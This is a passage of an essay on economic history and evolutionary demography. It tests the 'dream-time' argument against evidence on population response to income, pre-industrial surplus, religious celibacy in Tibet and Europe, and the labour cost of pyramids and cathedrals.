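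Outside England the evidence is more mixed. Deseau, using data on many countries from the eleventh century to the eighteenth, most often finds half-lives of around 120 years, though Spain's is under 50. Madsen and colleagues had earlier estimated 10 to 30 years for a panel of 17 countries. Deseau objects that they filled gaps in their data by interpolating between scattered historical sources, but one of his own datasets consists of simulated incomes. England's recovery after 1450 took about 150 years. With a half-life of 10 years, it would have been nearly complete in 40, unless later epidemics kept interrupting it. The shortest estimates therefore look wrong, at least for England, though a half-life of 30 years is harder to rule out.

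The response may have been weak because most English people were not close to starving. DeLong (2026) describes how very thin women ovulate irregularly and how a common cold can kill a malnourished child. These effects are strongest among people near the physical minimum. People above that minimum could still use extra income to marry earlier, but custom also affected when they married, and parents could spend the money on the children they already had.

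### Periods above subsistence

With adjustment this slow, a society could stay well above its long-run income for many generations. In the previous section's model, peasants needed about sixty years to recover half the income they lost to the king's levy. With the English half-lives, they would need more than a century, perhaps more than three centuries.

Technological progress could also keep incomes up for as long as it lasted, because population took time to catch up. Using their stronger estimate of the population response, Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3% per decade would eventually double real wages, and 6% would quadruple them. They suggest that this could explain the golden ages of ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic world and Holland. But such growth was unusual. World population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about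 0.4% per decade, which by the same formula would keep wages only about a tenth above their level in a stagnant economy. The typical farming society was therefore probably not far above subsistence, although some could stay well above it for centuries.

In the century after the Black Death, English labourers earned much more than their great-grandparents had, yet the population kept falling until about 1450. Plague had raised the income needed to keep the population steady, so these well-paid people were below subsistence until the population began to recover. A family in 1420 could afford more candles and masses than one in 1300, but it was no more likely to leave descendants. High wages are therefore a poor guide to whether selection had eased.

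The weak response to income has another consequence, which I think matters more for the dream-time argument.

If extra income produced few extra children, a family that gave up a luxury gained few extra descendants. In the previous section's flower-growing society, a family that gave up flowers for bread had 11% more bread and grew by 2.8 per 1,000 a year. It would grow by about 0.9 per 1,000 with the stronger of the two English estimates and 0.3 with the weaker. After 3,000 years, the ratio of people with a taste for flowers to people without it would still be about 6% of its initial value with the stronger estimate and 39% with the weaker, compared with almost nothing on the original numbers.

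These figures may understate the pressure because they describe how a whole population responded to changes in average income. A family richer than its neighbours can also outbid them for land and marriage partners, which a whole population cannot do. The calculation also applies only to practices that use up goods. Celibacy prevents births directly, however weakly births respond to income, so slow population growth protects it much less than it protects feasting or fine clothes.

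### The size of the surplus and who held it

Labourers' wages leave out the incomes of landlords, officials and kings. To include them, Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, start with how unequal a society can be without people at the bottom dying. The poorer the society, the lower this limit. In their example, 100 people each need 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050, one person can take at most 60, because the other 99 need 10 each. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has everything, is then only 4.7. If total income rises to 2,000, that person can take 1,010, and the Gini reaches 49.5.

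Let mean income be α times the bare physical minimum. Keeping everyone alive takes 1/α of output, so the surplus is (α − 1)/α of it. If α is 2, half of output is surplus. If the elite is tiny, the highest possible Gini is also (α − 1)/α, because the elite could take at most the whole surplus. This maximum rises with mean income along a curve that Milanovic and colleagues call the inequality possibility frontier. The extraction ratio is the measured Gini divided by the maximum.

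They estimated it for 28 societies, mostly from social tables, in which contemporaries or later scholars listed the main classes with their numbers and average incomes. They set the bare minimum at $300 a year in 1990 prices. The table gives some of the results, along with the surplus share calculated from the formula.

| Society | Mean income ÷ bare minimum | Surplus as share of output | Gini | Extraction ratio |
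|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 53% | 39.4 | 75% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 44% | 41.1 | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 53% | 36.7 | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 79% | 45.0 | 57% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 85% | 61.1 | 72% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 43% | 48.9 | 113% |
| France, 1788 | 3.8 | 74% | 55.9 | 76% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 44% | 24.5 | 55% |

The average extraction ratio across all 28 societies was 77%, compared with 44% in the modern countries that cover roughly the same territories. Pre-industrial elites took a much larger share of the income they could have taken, but less was available, so the average Gini was only slightly higher than in the modern countries, at 46 compared with 41.

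In 1290, England's population was near its medieval peak and wages were low, yet about half of output was still surplus, so even a crowded Malthusian country had the resources to build cathedrals.

The Roman Empire had about 55 million people with an average income of $633. The surplus could have kept another 61 million people alive at the bare minimum. If Rome had consisted of a tiny elite and an otherwise equal majority, an extraction ratio of 75% would mean that the elite held three-quarters of the surplus, or 39% of all income. Everyone else would have lived on about $384, or 28% above the minimum. The real distribution was less stark, since the Roman table has eleven classes and some of the surplus went to those in the middle. Even so, the concentration of surplus helps explain how the poorly paid labourers of Diocletian's edict could live in an empire full of temples, baths and amphitheatres.

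These results depend heavily on the $300 minimum. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* also cites Maddison's minimum of $400, which is meant to cover more than bodily needs. With that figure, the Roman surplus falls from 53% of output to 37%, and the extraction ratio rises to 107%, which would leave some Romans below the minimum. Byzantium's surplus falls to 25%. The mean incomes also come mostly from Maddison, so they share the weaknesses of the data that Ashraf and Galor used.

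Ratios above 100% already appear in the original results, for Mughal India and for colonial Mexico and its neighbours. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that these may reflect measurement error, or that some people may have lived below the minimum for a while by borrowing or selling their possessions. The low ratio for China comes from a table with only three classes. The finding that the surplus was large and very unequally held is more reliable than the ranking of any two countries.

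### Where the pressure was strongest

These results make monuments a weaker objection to the dream-time argument than they first appear, since the emperors and bishops who paid for them were rich. A pyramid is evidence that somebody controlled a great deal of grain, but it is little evidence of whether peasants near subsistence were willing to give up children for the sake of the dead.

Costly practices that ordinary families paid for themselves are a harder test, particularly in crowded times and places such as England around 1300 or eighteenth-century Florence and Delhi. If labourers there kept up expensive rituals on a wage that bought less than half of a respectable standard of living, wealth cannot explain those rituals. The same practices would be much less surprising in England in 1480, when wages were high and the population was growing.

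English wages rose after 1350 and fell after 1450, but wages alone cannot show whether wealth sustained costly practices. If it did, people should have spent more on them as wages rose and less as wages fell. But Henry VIII confiscated the monasteries' lands while wages were falling, so a decline in religious spending between 1450 and 1600 could reflect poorer households, the king's desire for land, or a change of doctrine.

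## Censuses and genealogies on religious celibacy

Sending a son to a monastery was a sacrifice that ordinary families could make or refuse, so it tests the dream-time argument better than a king's temple does. Counts of monks and nuns show how many people gave up having children. To find out whether their families had fewer descendants, we need genealogies that include the siblings who stayed at home.

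### How many people took vows

*Tibetan Buddhism and Mass Monasticism* (Goldstein 2010) describes a system designed to produce as many lifelong celibate monks as possible. The Dalai Lamas' government, which ruled from 1642 until the 1950s, treated the number of monks as a measure of the country's success. In Thailand, also Buddhist, only 1–2% of males were monks, and most did not stay for life.

The table's figures for Tibet as a whole come from Goldstein, who calls them crude guesses. The estimate for Central Tibet is by Ryavec and Bowman (2021), in *Comparing Historical Tibetan Population Estimates with the Monks and Nuns*, which also cites the historian J. C. Russell's estimate for England. The Mongolian figure comes from *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026).

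| Society | Share in religious life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval England | 1.6% of the population, at most 3% of males | Tax and other records; includes parish clergy |
| Tibet, 1951 | 20–30% of males | Exile government's estimate of 115,000 monks |
| Tibet, 1950s | 24% of males | Chinese government surveys, 120,000 monks |
| Central Tibet, before 1923 | 11–18% of males, about 6% of females | List of clergy, set against a population modelled from farmland |
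| Mongolia, early 20th century | Up to 40% of men | Ethnographic reports |

Ryavec and Bowman started from a list of 81,998 monks in 1,413 monasteries, which the Tibetan scholar Tsering Gyalpo had compiled from archives in Lhasa. They had no census of everyone else, so they estimated how much barley the region's farmland could yield with traditional methods. They divided the harvest by 320 kilograms per person per year, to cover food, seed and fodder. This gave a population of 0.98 to 1.44 million.

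They conclude that 18% of males were monks, but their totals imply only 11% to 17%, assuming equal numbers of men and women. The population estimate may include districts missing from the list. The great monasteries around Lhasa also housed monks from other parts of Tibet and from Mongolia, so some of these men were not local sons. Even the lowest figure is several times the English one.

Many of these monks worked. At Sera, one of the great monasteries near Lhasa, only about a quarter of the monks in the philosophical colleges were actively studying, and the others cooked, managed estates or did other jobs. Tibet therefore falls between the two cases in the earlier model, where celibates either did ordinary work or prayed all day while farmers supported them.

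Monasticism on this scale lasted for at least 250 years, or about ten generations. A Tibetan chief minister counted 97,538 monks in 1694, though his count and the modern ones cover somewhat different territory. In the earlier model, families that gave up a tenth of their children had a selection coefficient of about 0.09, which over ten generations would reduce the odds of the custom to 39% of their starting level. If 90% of families had the custom at the start, 78% would still have it at the end. The survival of mass monasticism from 1694 to 1951 is therefore compatible with quite strong selection against it.

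According to Study Buddhism's *Western Versus Traditional Tibetan Spiritual Students*, almost every household subscribed to the custom of giving a son to become a monk. That may well be true, but not every household can have given a son in every generation. If a fifth of men were monks, the rest each had one wife and the population was stable, couples raised 1.25 sons on average, so at most one couple in four could have given a son. The share would be higher where brothers shared a wife, as some Tibetans did. Nearly every family could still have followed a rule of giving a son when it had one to spare.

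### Monks' brothers in Gansu

The best genealogical evidence comes from *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022). In 2017 they surveyed 530 households of Amdo Tibetans in 21 farming and herding villages in Gansu, western China. These families had 268 living monks and five nuns. The eldest son usually inherited the household, and most boys who became monks were his younger brothers.

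Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen. The analysis covered 934 men born since 1961, most of whom had no brothers. Women married to monks' brothers had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Monks' sisters had no more children than other women with brothers.

The likely reason is that sons compete for their parents' herd and land, and monks don't inherit. In a separate study of the same population, the team found that monks' brothers were also wealthier. Monks are paid for performing rituals and command respect, so they might have helped their brothers in other ways. But then eldest sons with a monk brother should have had more children than those with no brothers, and the two groups had about the same number.

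This alone doesn't show whether the family gained, because we also have to count the children the monk would have had. The inclusive-fitness test described earlier can be written as Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours a sacrifice when rB > C. C is the number of children the monk gives up, B is the number of extra nieces and nephews, and r is a person's relatedness to those nieces and nephews divided by that person's relatedness to the monk's own children. For the monk r is ½, so he needs more than two extra nieces and nephews for every child he gives up, while for his parents r is 1, so they need more than one.

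Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) point out in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* that an increase of 1.75 times may not be enough even for the parents. If two brothers would have had the same number of children, the one who stays has to have twice as many to make up for the one who leaves. With three brothers, the remaining two need only 1.5 times as many each, but few families in Gansu had three sons because the government had limited them to three children since the late 1980s.

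Replying in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption that brothers would have had equal numbers of children. Among laymen with a brother, eldest sons averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45. Among 134 eldest sons with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. If the others averaged 1.08, the monk's departure gave his brother about 0.64 extra children.

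| Children the younger son would have had | Extra nieces and nephews his parents need | Extra nieces and nephews he needs | Estimated extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the parents have more grandchildren, but the monk's own inclusive fitness falls. In the second row, both the number of grandchildren and the monk's inclusive fitness fall. The truth probably lies between the two rows. The men in the survey were aged about 17 to 56, and younger brothers had had less time to have children, so 0.45 must understate how many they would eventually have. The 1.59 is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1.1 to 2.3.

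The first row matches the mathematical model that Micheletti and colleagues published with their original results. In that model, celibacy is never worthwhile if a monk merely refrains from marrying, because any man in the area can take the place he leaves. It can be worthwhile if it gives his brothers an advantage over other men. Parents who choose for their sons should send one to the monastery when his brothers gain more than he loses, whereas a boy choosing for himself should require a larger gain. Celibacy becomes less worthwhile as it spreads, because having a monk for a brother gives less of an advantage when many men have one, and because each new monk gives up more when there are fewer competitors for marriage. Only a minority of men therefore become monks, though the minority is larger when parents decide than when boys decide for themselves.

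### Did the parents have more grandchildren?

Counting grandchildren avoids guessing how many children a monk would have had. Micheletti and colleagues originally found that men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men with only lay sons. But their comparison group included men with one son or none, who rarely or never had a son become a monk. Von Pein and colleagues asked them to repeat the analysis using only men with at least two sons.

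This left 236 men, of whom 140 had a monk son. These fathers had an estimated 1.14 times as many grandchildren as the others, but the margin of error ran from 0.86 to 1.51. At the lower end, s would be 0.14, enough to halve the odds of the custom in about five generations. At the upper end, the custom would have spread rapidly. Micheletti and colleagues fairly emphasise that the estimate hardly changed and that there is no sign that giving a son to a monastery reduced the number of grandchildren, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial reduction.

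They add that their model predicts an advantage for monks' fathers only while the practice is still spreading. Once it has reached a stable level, fathers with and without monk sons should do equally well. This makes their theory hard to test, because only a clear disadvantage would count against it.

These villages were also not Malthusian. Besides limiting births, the state had collectivised the herds and then divided them up again, and many families now earned wages or received government benefits. The results support the idea that brothers compete for family property, but we can't use them to estimate how strongly selection acted on Tibetan families in 1700. The most striking apparent counterexample to the dream-time argument, in which up to a quarter of men gave up having children, therefore has not refuted it.

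### Wealth, compulsion and households of unrelated monks

Rich families may have been able to afford both a monk and many grandchildren. Micheletti and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the number of yaks each household owned, but this made little difference. However, they only had herd sizes from 2017, not from when the parents decided to send a son to the monastery. Having a monk brother may itself make a man richer, so his 2017 herd is a poor guide to his parents' wealth. The state had shared out livestock according to household size in 1981, which should have reduced the differences in wealth between families, at least for decisions made soon afterwards.

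Parents may also have chosen sons who would have had few children anyway. Lamas sometimes advised that a sick boy enter the monastery if he recovered. Goldstein quotes a monastery official who took in two sons of an aunt so poor that she had more children than animals. If such boys were unlikely to marry, their vows did little to reduce the number of grandchildren their parents could expect.

Most of Goldstein's evidence supports the assumption that parents decided. Boys usually entered the monastery between the ages of six and twelve, before they had any sexual experience, and most parents told their son what they had decided. The monastery formally asked the boy whether he wanted to be a monk, but if he later ran away, older monks brought him back by force. If he reached home, his parents scolded him and returned him. Many former runaways told Goldstein about this as adults, laughing at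 how foolish they had been.

Study Buddhism gives a gentler account, in which parents and child always agreed and either could suggest the idea. Some boys were surely keen, but a seven-year-old's consent is a weak check on his parents, and Goldstein's account rests on what monks remembered. Personal vocation probably mattered more for adults who took vows. Hamilton's rule makes their choice harder to explain as a benefit to relatives, because it takes twice as many extra nieces and nephews to make up for their own lost children as it takes to make up for their parents' lost grandchildren.

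Life inside the monastery did not always help the family either. A new boy moved in with an older monk, who fed and housed him in return for work and any income he earned. The older monk might be an uncle or just a friend of a friend. When the older monk died, his rooms and property normally went to the younger one, whether or not they were related. Families sometimes sent food to their sons, and successful monks sometimes helped their relatives. A monk left his share of the family land to his brothers, but what he acquired later could go to someone outside the family.

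### Nuns and priests in Europe

If families used celibacy to avoid dividing their property, we would expect them to have sent daughters to convents wherever marrying them off was expensive. The Portuguese high nobility fits this prediction well. Boone (1986), in *Parental Investment and Elite Family Structure in Preindustrial States*, used a seventeenth-century compilation of genealogies to trace more than 3,700 members of the 25 highest houses, born between about 1380 and 1580. Among legitimate daughters who reached adulthood, 11 of 140 (8%) born to the first generation became nuns, compared with 112 of 275 (41%) born to the fifth.

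Daughters of the highest-ranking families were the most likely to become nuns. A noblewoman needed a dowry to marry, and her family could gain more descendants by spending the money on a son, since a rich man could marry several times and have children outside marriage. Younger daughters were much less likely to marry than their eldest sisters. Younger sons had poor prospects too, and many died fighting in Morocco or India. Eldest sons averaged 3.10 children who survived to adulthood. Fourth and later sons averaged 1.66, and only 39% of them ever married. A vow by one of these younger sons would therefore have deprived his parents of about half as many grandchildren as a vow by the heir.

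Boone's figures show who took vows, but he did not test whether nuns' siblings had more children as a result. The average number of surviving children per man fell from 3.25 in the first generation to 1.51 in the fifth, while convents were filling up. Boone attributes both trends to growing competition for a limited number of titles. Convents may have softened the effects of that competition, but they did not stop the decline. These families were also far above subsistence, so their behaviour is better evidence of how elites protected a surplus than of what poor families could sustain.

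Irish priests came from further down the social scale, though not from the bottom. Census and land records for 46 Catholic priests born in County Limerick between 1867 and 1911 show that they came disproportionately from landholding families, with larger and more valuable holdings than the local average. Their families also had more sons than the national average but about the same number of daughters. This could mean that parents with too many heirs sent one into the church.

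The priests' families may have had extra sons simply because each son was another chance to produce a priest. Even if every boy in Ireland had been equally likely to become a priest, a sample of priests would have come from families with more sons than average. The land records are harder to explain this way, but wealth could again be the cause, since a prosperous farmer could more easily pay to educate a priest. Without counts of the priests' nieces and nephews, we can't tell whether their families gained.

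Šaffa and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. They found it mainly in monogamous societies. It also tended to occur where people inherited land, though this result was less certain. Their statistical model gave a 93% probability that monks were more common where the groom's family made large payments at marriage, and a 76% probability that nuns were more common where the bride's family did. South Korea's Chungcheong province, for example, where daughters received large dowries, had three times as many nunneries as monasteries.

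The pattern is suggestive, but a few religions account for much of it. Buddhism and Christianity carried monastic rules into many societies, so the 51 cases are far from independent. Šaffa and colleagues allowed for religion and for shared ancestry between languages, and found that religion accounted for about twice as much of the variation in whether a society had celibates. They also had to treat a society as having no celibates when ethnographers didn't mention any. Some societies that should have had nuns did not. High-caste Hindu families, for example, paid heavy dowries without sending daughters to convents, perhaps because some of them killed infant girls instead.

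In Tibet, where land passed mainly to sons, a woman who became a nun freed little property for her siblings. That may be why the Gansu survey found so few nuns. But Ryavec and Bowman found that nuns outnumbered monks in four remote districts of Central Tibet, and Šaffa and colleagues cite a Nepalese village, Sama, where 19% of women and girls were nuns because daughters had few chances to marry. When several brothers share a wife, some women are left without husbands. Such a woman gave up few or no children by becoming a nun, even if her vow did not benefit her brothers.

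### Staying single without a vow

Many Europeans who never took a religious vow also never married. In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal described a marriage pattern unique to north-western Europe, in which women typically married in their mid-twenties and a tenth or more stayed single for life. In most other parts of the world, women married younger and nearly all of them married. The English clergy, at 1.6% of the population, could account for only a small part of the lifelong singleness. The pattern also continued in England long after the Reformation had ended monastic life there.

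Most of these single people were not following a religious ideal. Couples were expected to set up their own household, and many servants and younger children could not afford one. If wages rose or a brother died, they could still marry, whereas a nun normally could not. Late marriage also reduced births without requiring lifelong celibacy. Boone cites figures for British ducal families in which the average age at marriage rose between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries from 17.1 to 24.7 for women and from 22.4 to 30.5 for men.

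Monks often would not have had a normal family life even without their vows, which reduces the number of descendants they gave up. Suppose a landless younger son has a 40% chance of marrying and would raise three children if he did. His vow then means 1.2 fewer children on average, not three. His parents have as many grandchildren as before if his brothers and sisters raise 1.2 extra children, and his own inclusive fitness is unchanged if they raise 2.4. In a society where nearly every man marries, both numbers would be more than twice as high. Religious celibacy should therefore have been easiest to sustain where many people were going to stay single anyway, but in such places it is also the weakest evidence of whether people would sacrifice descendants for their beliefs.

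### When recruits stop coming

A celibate order depends entirely on outsiders for its next generation. If its members join at 20 and die at 60, it has to replace 2.5% of them every year, and without recruits it disappears within forty years. The Shakers, a Protestant sect that came to America from England in 1774, required all members to be celibate. They grew by converting adults, sometimes whole families, and by taking in orphans, and had several thousand members by the mid-nineteenth century. Then converts became scarce, most of the children they had raised left as adults, and by the early twenty-first century only a handful of Shakers remained.

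When a whole family became Shakers, the parents stopped having children. If willingness to join ran in families, each conversion made the next convert harder to find. Hanson argues that a trait will dwindle in this way if it does not help its carriers reproduce. A Tibetan family that sent a younger son to a monastery still had an heir at home, who could marry and later send a son of his own. Gansu's monasteries closed in 1958 and began to reopen only in the late 1970s, but parents soon resumed sending boys. The custom survived two decades without recruits because the families who supplied the monks had kept having children.

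## Archaeology and building records on monumental art

A monument uses up food and working days that could have supported more people, although, unlike a monk's vow, it does not stop anyone from having children. In the earlier model, a 10% levy left the population at most 19% smaller. To judge how a real pyramid or cathedral affected population, we need to know what share of the society's labour went into it. The estimates are rough, but most are lower than we might expect from the size of the buildings.

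### From stone to working days

Few ancient builders left accounts, so archaeologists usually estimate labour from a structure's volume and the working days needed to quarry, move and set each block. These rates often come from experiments. In 1991 the archaeologist Mark Lehner and the stonemason Roger Hopkins built a small pyramid near Giza for a television programme. Twelve quarrymen cut 186 blocks in 22 days, or about 1.4 working days per block. But they used iron tools, while the ancient Egyptians had copper and stone ones, and few crews could work at that pace for twenty years.

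Historians can use the surviving accounts of one building to estimate the labour that others needed. Owen's *The Economic Legacy of Gothic Cathedral Building* describes how H. Thomas Johnson did this for medieval England, using the records of Westminster Abbey. Johnson first assumed that churches needed labour in proportion to their volume. Critics objected that labour depends on surface area, because masons build walls and vaults around empty space. A church twice as long, wide and high as another has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so scaling down from a large abbey by volume underestimates the labour that small churches needed. Johnson redid the calculation and got an average workforce of at most 1,315 men a year, close to his earlier estimate of 1,175 to 1,475.

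The volumes are uncertain too. Owen estimated the volumes of Amiens cathedral and Notre-Dame de Paris from scale drawings and published dimensions, and got about half the published figures.

### The Great Pyramid

The Egyptians built the Great Pyramid for King Khufu in about 2560 BC. It was originally 147 metres high and 230 metres along each side, which gives a volume of 230² × 147 ÷ 3, or 2.6 million cubic metres. It contains roughly 2.3 million blocks averaging 2.6 tonnes each.

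Moving the blocks probably took most of the labour. The average stone in a pyramid sits at a quarter of the full height, or 37 metres, so lifting an average block took about 0.9 megajoules. (One megajoule lifts a tonne by about 100 metres.) Dragging the block 500 metres along a smooth, wet track, with friction equal to a fifth of its weight, took another 2.6 megajoules. If each man supplied one megajoule of useful pull a day, moving a block took 3.5 man-days. With an 800-metre route, friction of three-tenths and only 0.4 megajoules per man per day, the same block took about 17.5 man-days.

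The table combines these figures with low and high guesses for the other tasks. It assumes 300 working days a year and counts 30% of Egypt's population as men of working age.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrying, working days per block | 1.5 | 5 |
| Hauling and lifting | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Shaping and setting | 2 | 7.5 |
| Multiplier for ramps, tools, food and shipping | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total working days | 32 million | 173 million |
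| Years of building | 25 | 20 |
| Average workforce | 4,300 | 29,000 |
| Population of Egypt | 2 million | 1 million |
| Share of men of working age | 0.7% | 9.6% |

The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme, because the assumptions in each column all shift the estimate in the same direction. Lehner's own estimate is 20,000 to 25,000 workers, which would be about 5% of the men in a country of 1.5 million people.

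Two thousand years later, the Greek historian Herodotus reported that gangs of 100,000 men worked in three-month shifts for twenty years. If 100,000 men were always on site, they would have been a third of all the men in the high column, which is hard to believe. If he meant that 100,000 men each worked one three-month shift a year, they did the work of 25,000 full-time workers, which is close to Lehner's figure.

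Egypt did not keep up this effort for long. The Old Kingdom lasted about five centuries, and its royal pyramids contain roughly four times as much stone as Khufu's, but most of that stone dates from a single century. Averaged over the whole period, even the high estimate comes to less than 2% of male labour. A society near subsistence could probably sustain that for a very long time, especially as no peasant family could opt out.

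### How much of France went into churches?

Johnson estimates that building England's great churches occupied less than 0.5% of adult men between 1100 and 1400. According to Owen, northern France built 80 cathedrals and nearly 500 other churches of cathedral size between 1170 and 1270. That is six times as many buildings as Johnson counted in England, in a third of the time, which implies eighteen times as much labour a year. France had about four times as many people as England, and Owen concludes that church building employed about 2.5% of its workforce.

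This is probably too high for France as a whole. Owen treats Johnson's "less than a half percent" as exactly half a percent. Eighteen times 1,315 is about 24,000 men, only 0.9% of working-age men in a country of 9.2 million. But most of the builders were in the north. If half the population lived there, builders were about 1.7% of the north's working-age men.

Estimates for the Paris Basin, where Gothic architecture began, are much higher. In *Boundaries that Delineate Periods in Art History between 1090 and 1180*, James explains how he and a quantity surveyor estimated the cost of Chartres cathedral. He later extended this work to 670 churches. Creation of Gothic's *How many built all the churches* (2021) converts these costs into workers. At modern Australian wages, peak annual spending on Chartres would have employed 340 men, including quarrymen and carters. Chartres accounted for about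 a tenth of the region's church building, which implies 3,400 men in all.

James then counts five dependent workers for every builder and about four people per family, and multiplies by three to allow for lost churches. This brings the total to nearly 200,000 people, or 10% of the population. But the 3,400 builders were only about 0.6% of the region's men of working age, and tripling their number to allow for lost churches gives 1.7%. The 10% therefore measures how many people had some connection with church building, including the builders' children, rather than how much labour it took.

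Modern costs also reflect modern machinery, so Creation of Gothic's *Units of construction* raises them by 70% to allow for technical improvements and the loss of hand-crafting. This adjustment would bring the labour share to nearly 3%.

*How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost* estimates that an average of 21.5% of the Paris Basin's economy was spent on Gothic churches between 1100 and 1250. It counts more than 1,400 churches, twice as many as James costed, and ties only 1.5% directly to the implicit cost of labour. The rest is hard to explain, because the cost of stone and timber was mainly the wages of the people who cut and carted them. James finds that spending before 1120 and after 1240 was at most a third of its peak, so an average of 21.5% would imply a far larger share around 1200.

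| Place and period | What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1100–1400 (Johnson, in Owen) | Builders | Under 0.5% of adult men |
| Northern France, 1170–1270 (Owen) | Builders | 2.5% of the workforce |
| Paris Basin, about 1200 (Creation of Gothic) | Builders, suppliers and their families | 10% of the population |
| Paris Basin, 1100–1250 (*How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost*) | All costs | 21.5% of the economy |

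*Megastructures of the Middle Ages* puts all building, secular and religious, at perhaps as much as 5% of the medieval western economy. An estimate of 1% to 3% for churches in their busiest region fits this better than 21.5%. If about half of output was surplus, as in England in 1290, church building used perhaps 2% to 6% of the surplus.

### Church building from 700 to 1500

The broadest evidence comes from Eltjo Buringh, Bruce Campbell, Auke Rijpma and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who traced the construction of 1,695 churches in 1,144 places. *Church Building in the Middle Ages* (Van Zanden 2020) lists the countries as England, France, Germany, Switzerland, the Low Countries and Italy. For each town, the team recorded the church area added in each century. *From Sticks to Bricks* (Johannes 2024), which uses the German part of the data, notes that the data also include changes in height and volume.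 Calculating a share of output from square metres requires an assumption about construction costs.

Building per head increased after 1000, grew rapidly in the twelfth century and levelled off by 1300. It then fell steeply during the Great Famine and the Black Death, and began to recover only in the early fifteenth century, mostly in the Low Countries. In Italy it tripled between about 1060 and 1120, and after the plague it was roughly half its 1300 level.

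*Holy Growth* (Salvo and Weisdorf, 2026) finds a similar link with prosperity in data on more than 50,000 Italian church buildings. Between 1328 and 1861, a 1% rise in long-run income per head was associated with about 1.7% more new church area, and a 1% rise in population with 1.5% more. The income estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2% to 3.2%. Older churches are also less likely to have survived, though excluding buildings with missing dates or sizes gives similar main results.

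This could mean that wealth sustained church building, as the dream-time argument would suggest, but the wealth probably did not belong to labourers. English wages rose steeply after the Black Death, just when building per head collapsed across most of western Europe. Before 1300, building boomed while the population was growing. This pattern fits a surplus held by landlords and bishops, whose rents rose as land became scarce and fell when plague left fewer tenants. The fall in building also has a simpler explanation, since a town that had lost half its people already had enough churches.

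Religion also affected the timing of church building. In southern France, building increased in the fourteenth century while it fell elsewhere, perhaps because the Church was celebrating its suppression of the Cathars, a heretical movement. Van Zanden remarks that the building series may also measure how strongly people believed. *Church building and the economy during Europe’s ‘Age of the Cathedrals’, 700-1500* (Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues, 2017) leaves open whether so much building helped a poor economy or burdened it.

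### Work between harvests

Building a monument used fewer resources than the total labour implies if the builders would otherwise have been idle. The Nile covered Egypt's fields for several months each year, when farmers had less to do and boats could carry stone close to Giza. Suppose an idle man eats 2,400 calories a day and a man hauling stone eats 3,600. Employing the idle man then takes only 1,200 extra calories, a third of what he eats while working. If half the working days in the high estimate for the Great Pyramid fell in the flood season, the pyramid used the equivalent of about 6.4% of Egypt's male labour instead of 9.6%.

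The saving is smaller if farmers would otherwise have done useful work, such as repairing canals, making cloth or clearing new land, which might have helped them support more children. Some of Khufu's workers were not seasonal. In a surviving logbook, an official named Merer recorded his crew ferrying limestone to Giza month after month.

Cathedral masons were more specialised still. Owen mentions an abbey that employed 131 masons at eighteen different rates of pay in 1278–80, and masons elsewhere who left for other sites when their pay stopped. Unlike carters and labourers, who could go home for the harvest, masons lived by building. Owen thinks cathedrals worked like modern public works, creating jobs and stimulating trade. That may be true of towns with unemployed labourers, but spending by bishops could not create more farmland, and farmland was the ultimate limit on population.

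### Building before farming

Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey, shows that people did not need farms to build on a large scale. From about 9500 BC, hunter-gatherers raised rings of carved T-shaped pillars, the largest about 5.5 metres tall and weighing perhaps ten tonnes. Archaeologists have found there many bones of gazelle and other wild animals, and remains of wild cereals, but no domesticated crops or livestock.

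This complicates Hanson's picture of foragers whose illusions seldom hurt them much, but the burden may have been modest. If friction was three-tenths of a pillar's weight and each person could pull with 30 kilograms of force, dragging a ten-tonne pillar took about 100 people. Few foraging bands could supply that many, so several probably had to cooperate. They may have gathered when food was plentiful, since many of the gazelle seem to have been killed between midsummer and autumn. More recent excavations have uncovered what look like houses, which suggests that some people stayed longer.

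People kept using and rebuilding the site for around 1,500 years, or sixty generations. If the custom had passed only from parent to child and reduced its holders' descendants by 5% per generation, the ratio of holders to non-holders would have fallen to about 5% of its starting level. With a 1% reduction, it would have fallen to 55%. Either the custom reduced descendants only slightly, or the gatherings brought benefits such as marriage partners and allies. We know too little about how many people lived nearby to say which.

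### Waste as insurance

The archaeologist Robert Dunnell proposed in 1989 that monuments could be adaptive because they used up resources. *The Concept of Waste in an Evolutionary Archaeology* (Dunnell 1999) defines waste as energy that goes to something other than reproduction. People who have fewer children need less food, and in a crisis they can use the time they normally spend on ritual or building to find food instead. In places with severe and unpredictable shortages, a population living at the limit of its food supply could be wiped out while its wasteful neighbours survived.

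In *Reproductive Tradeoffs In Uncertain Environments*, Madsen, Lipo and Cannon add a mechanism that biologists call bet-hedging. Growth multiplies across generations, so long-run success depends on its geometric mean, not the ordinary average. Suppose one line of families grows by 60% in good generations and halves in bad ones, while another grows by 10% and shrinks by 10%. The first has the higher average, 1.05 against 1.00. But after ten good generations and ten bad ones, the first has shrunk to 11% of its original size and the second to 90%. In Madsen and colleagues' example, the best family size is ten children in good years, eight in middling years and four in bad ones. If the three kinds of year are equally common, families of six do best in the long run.

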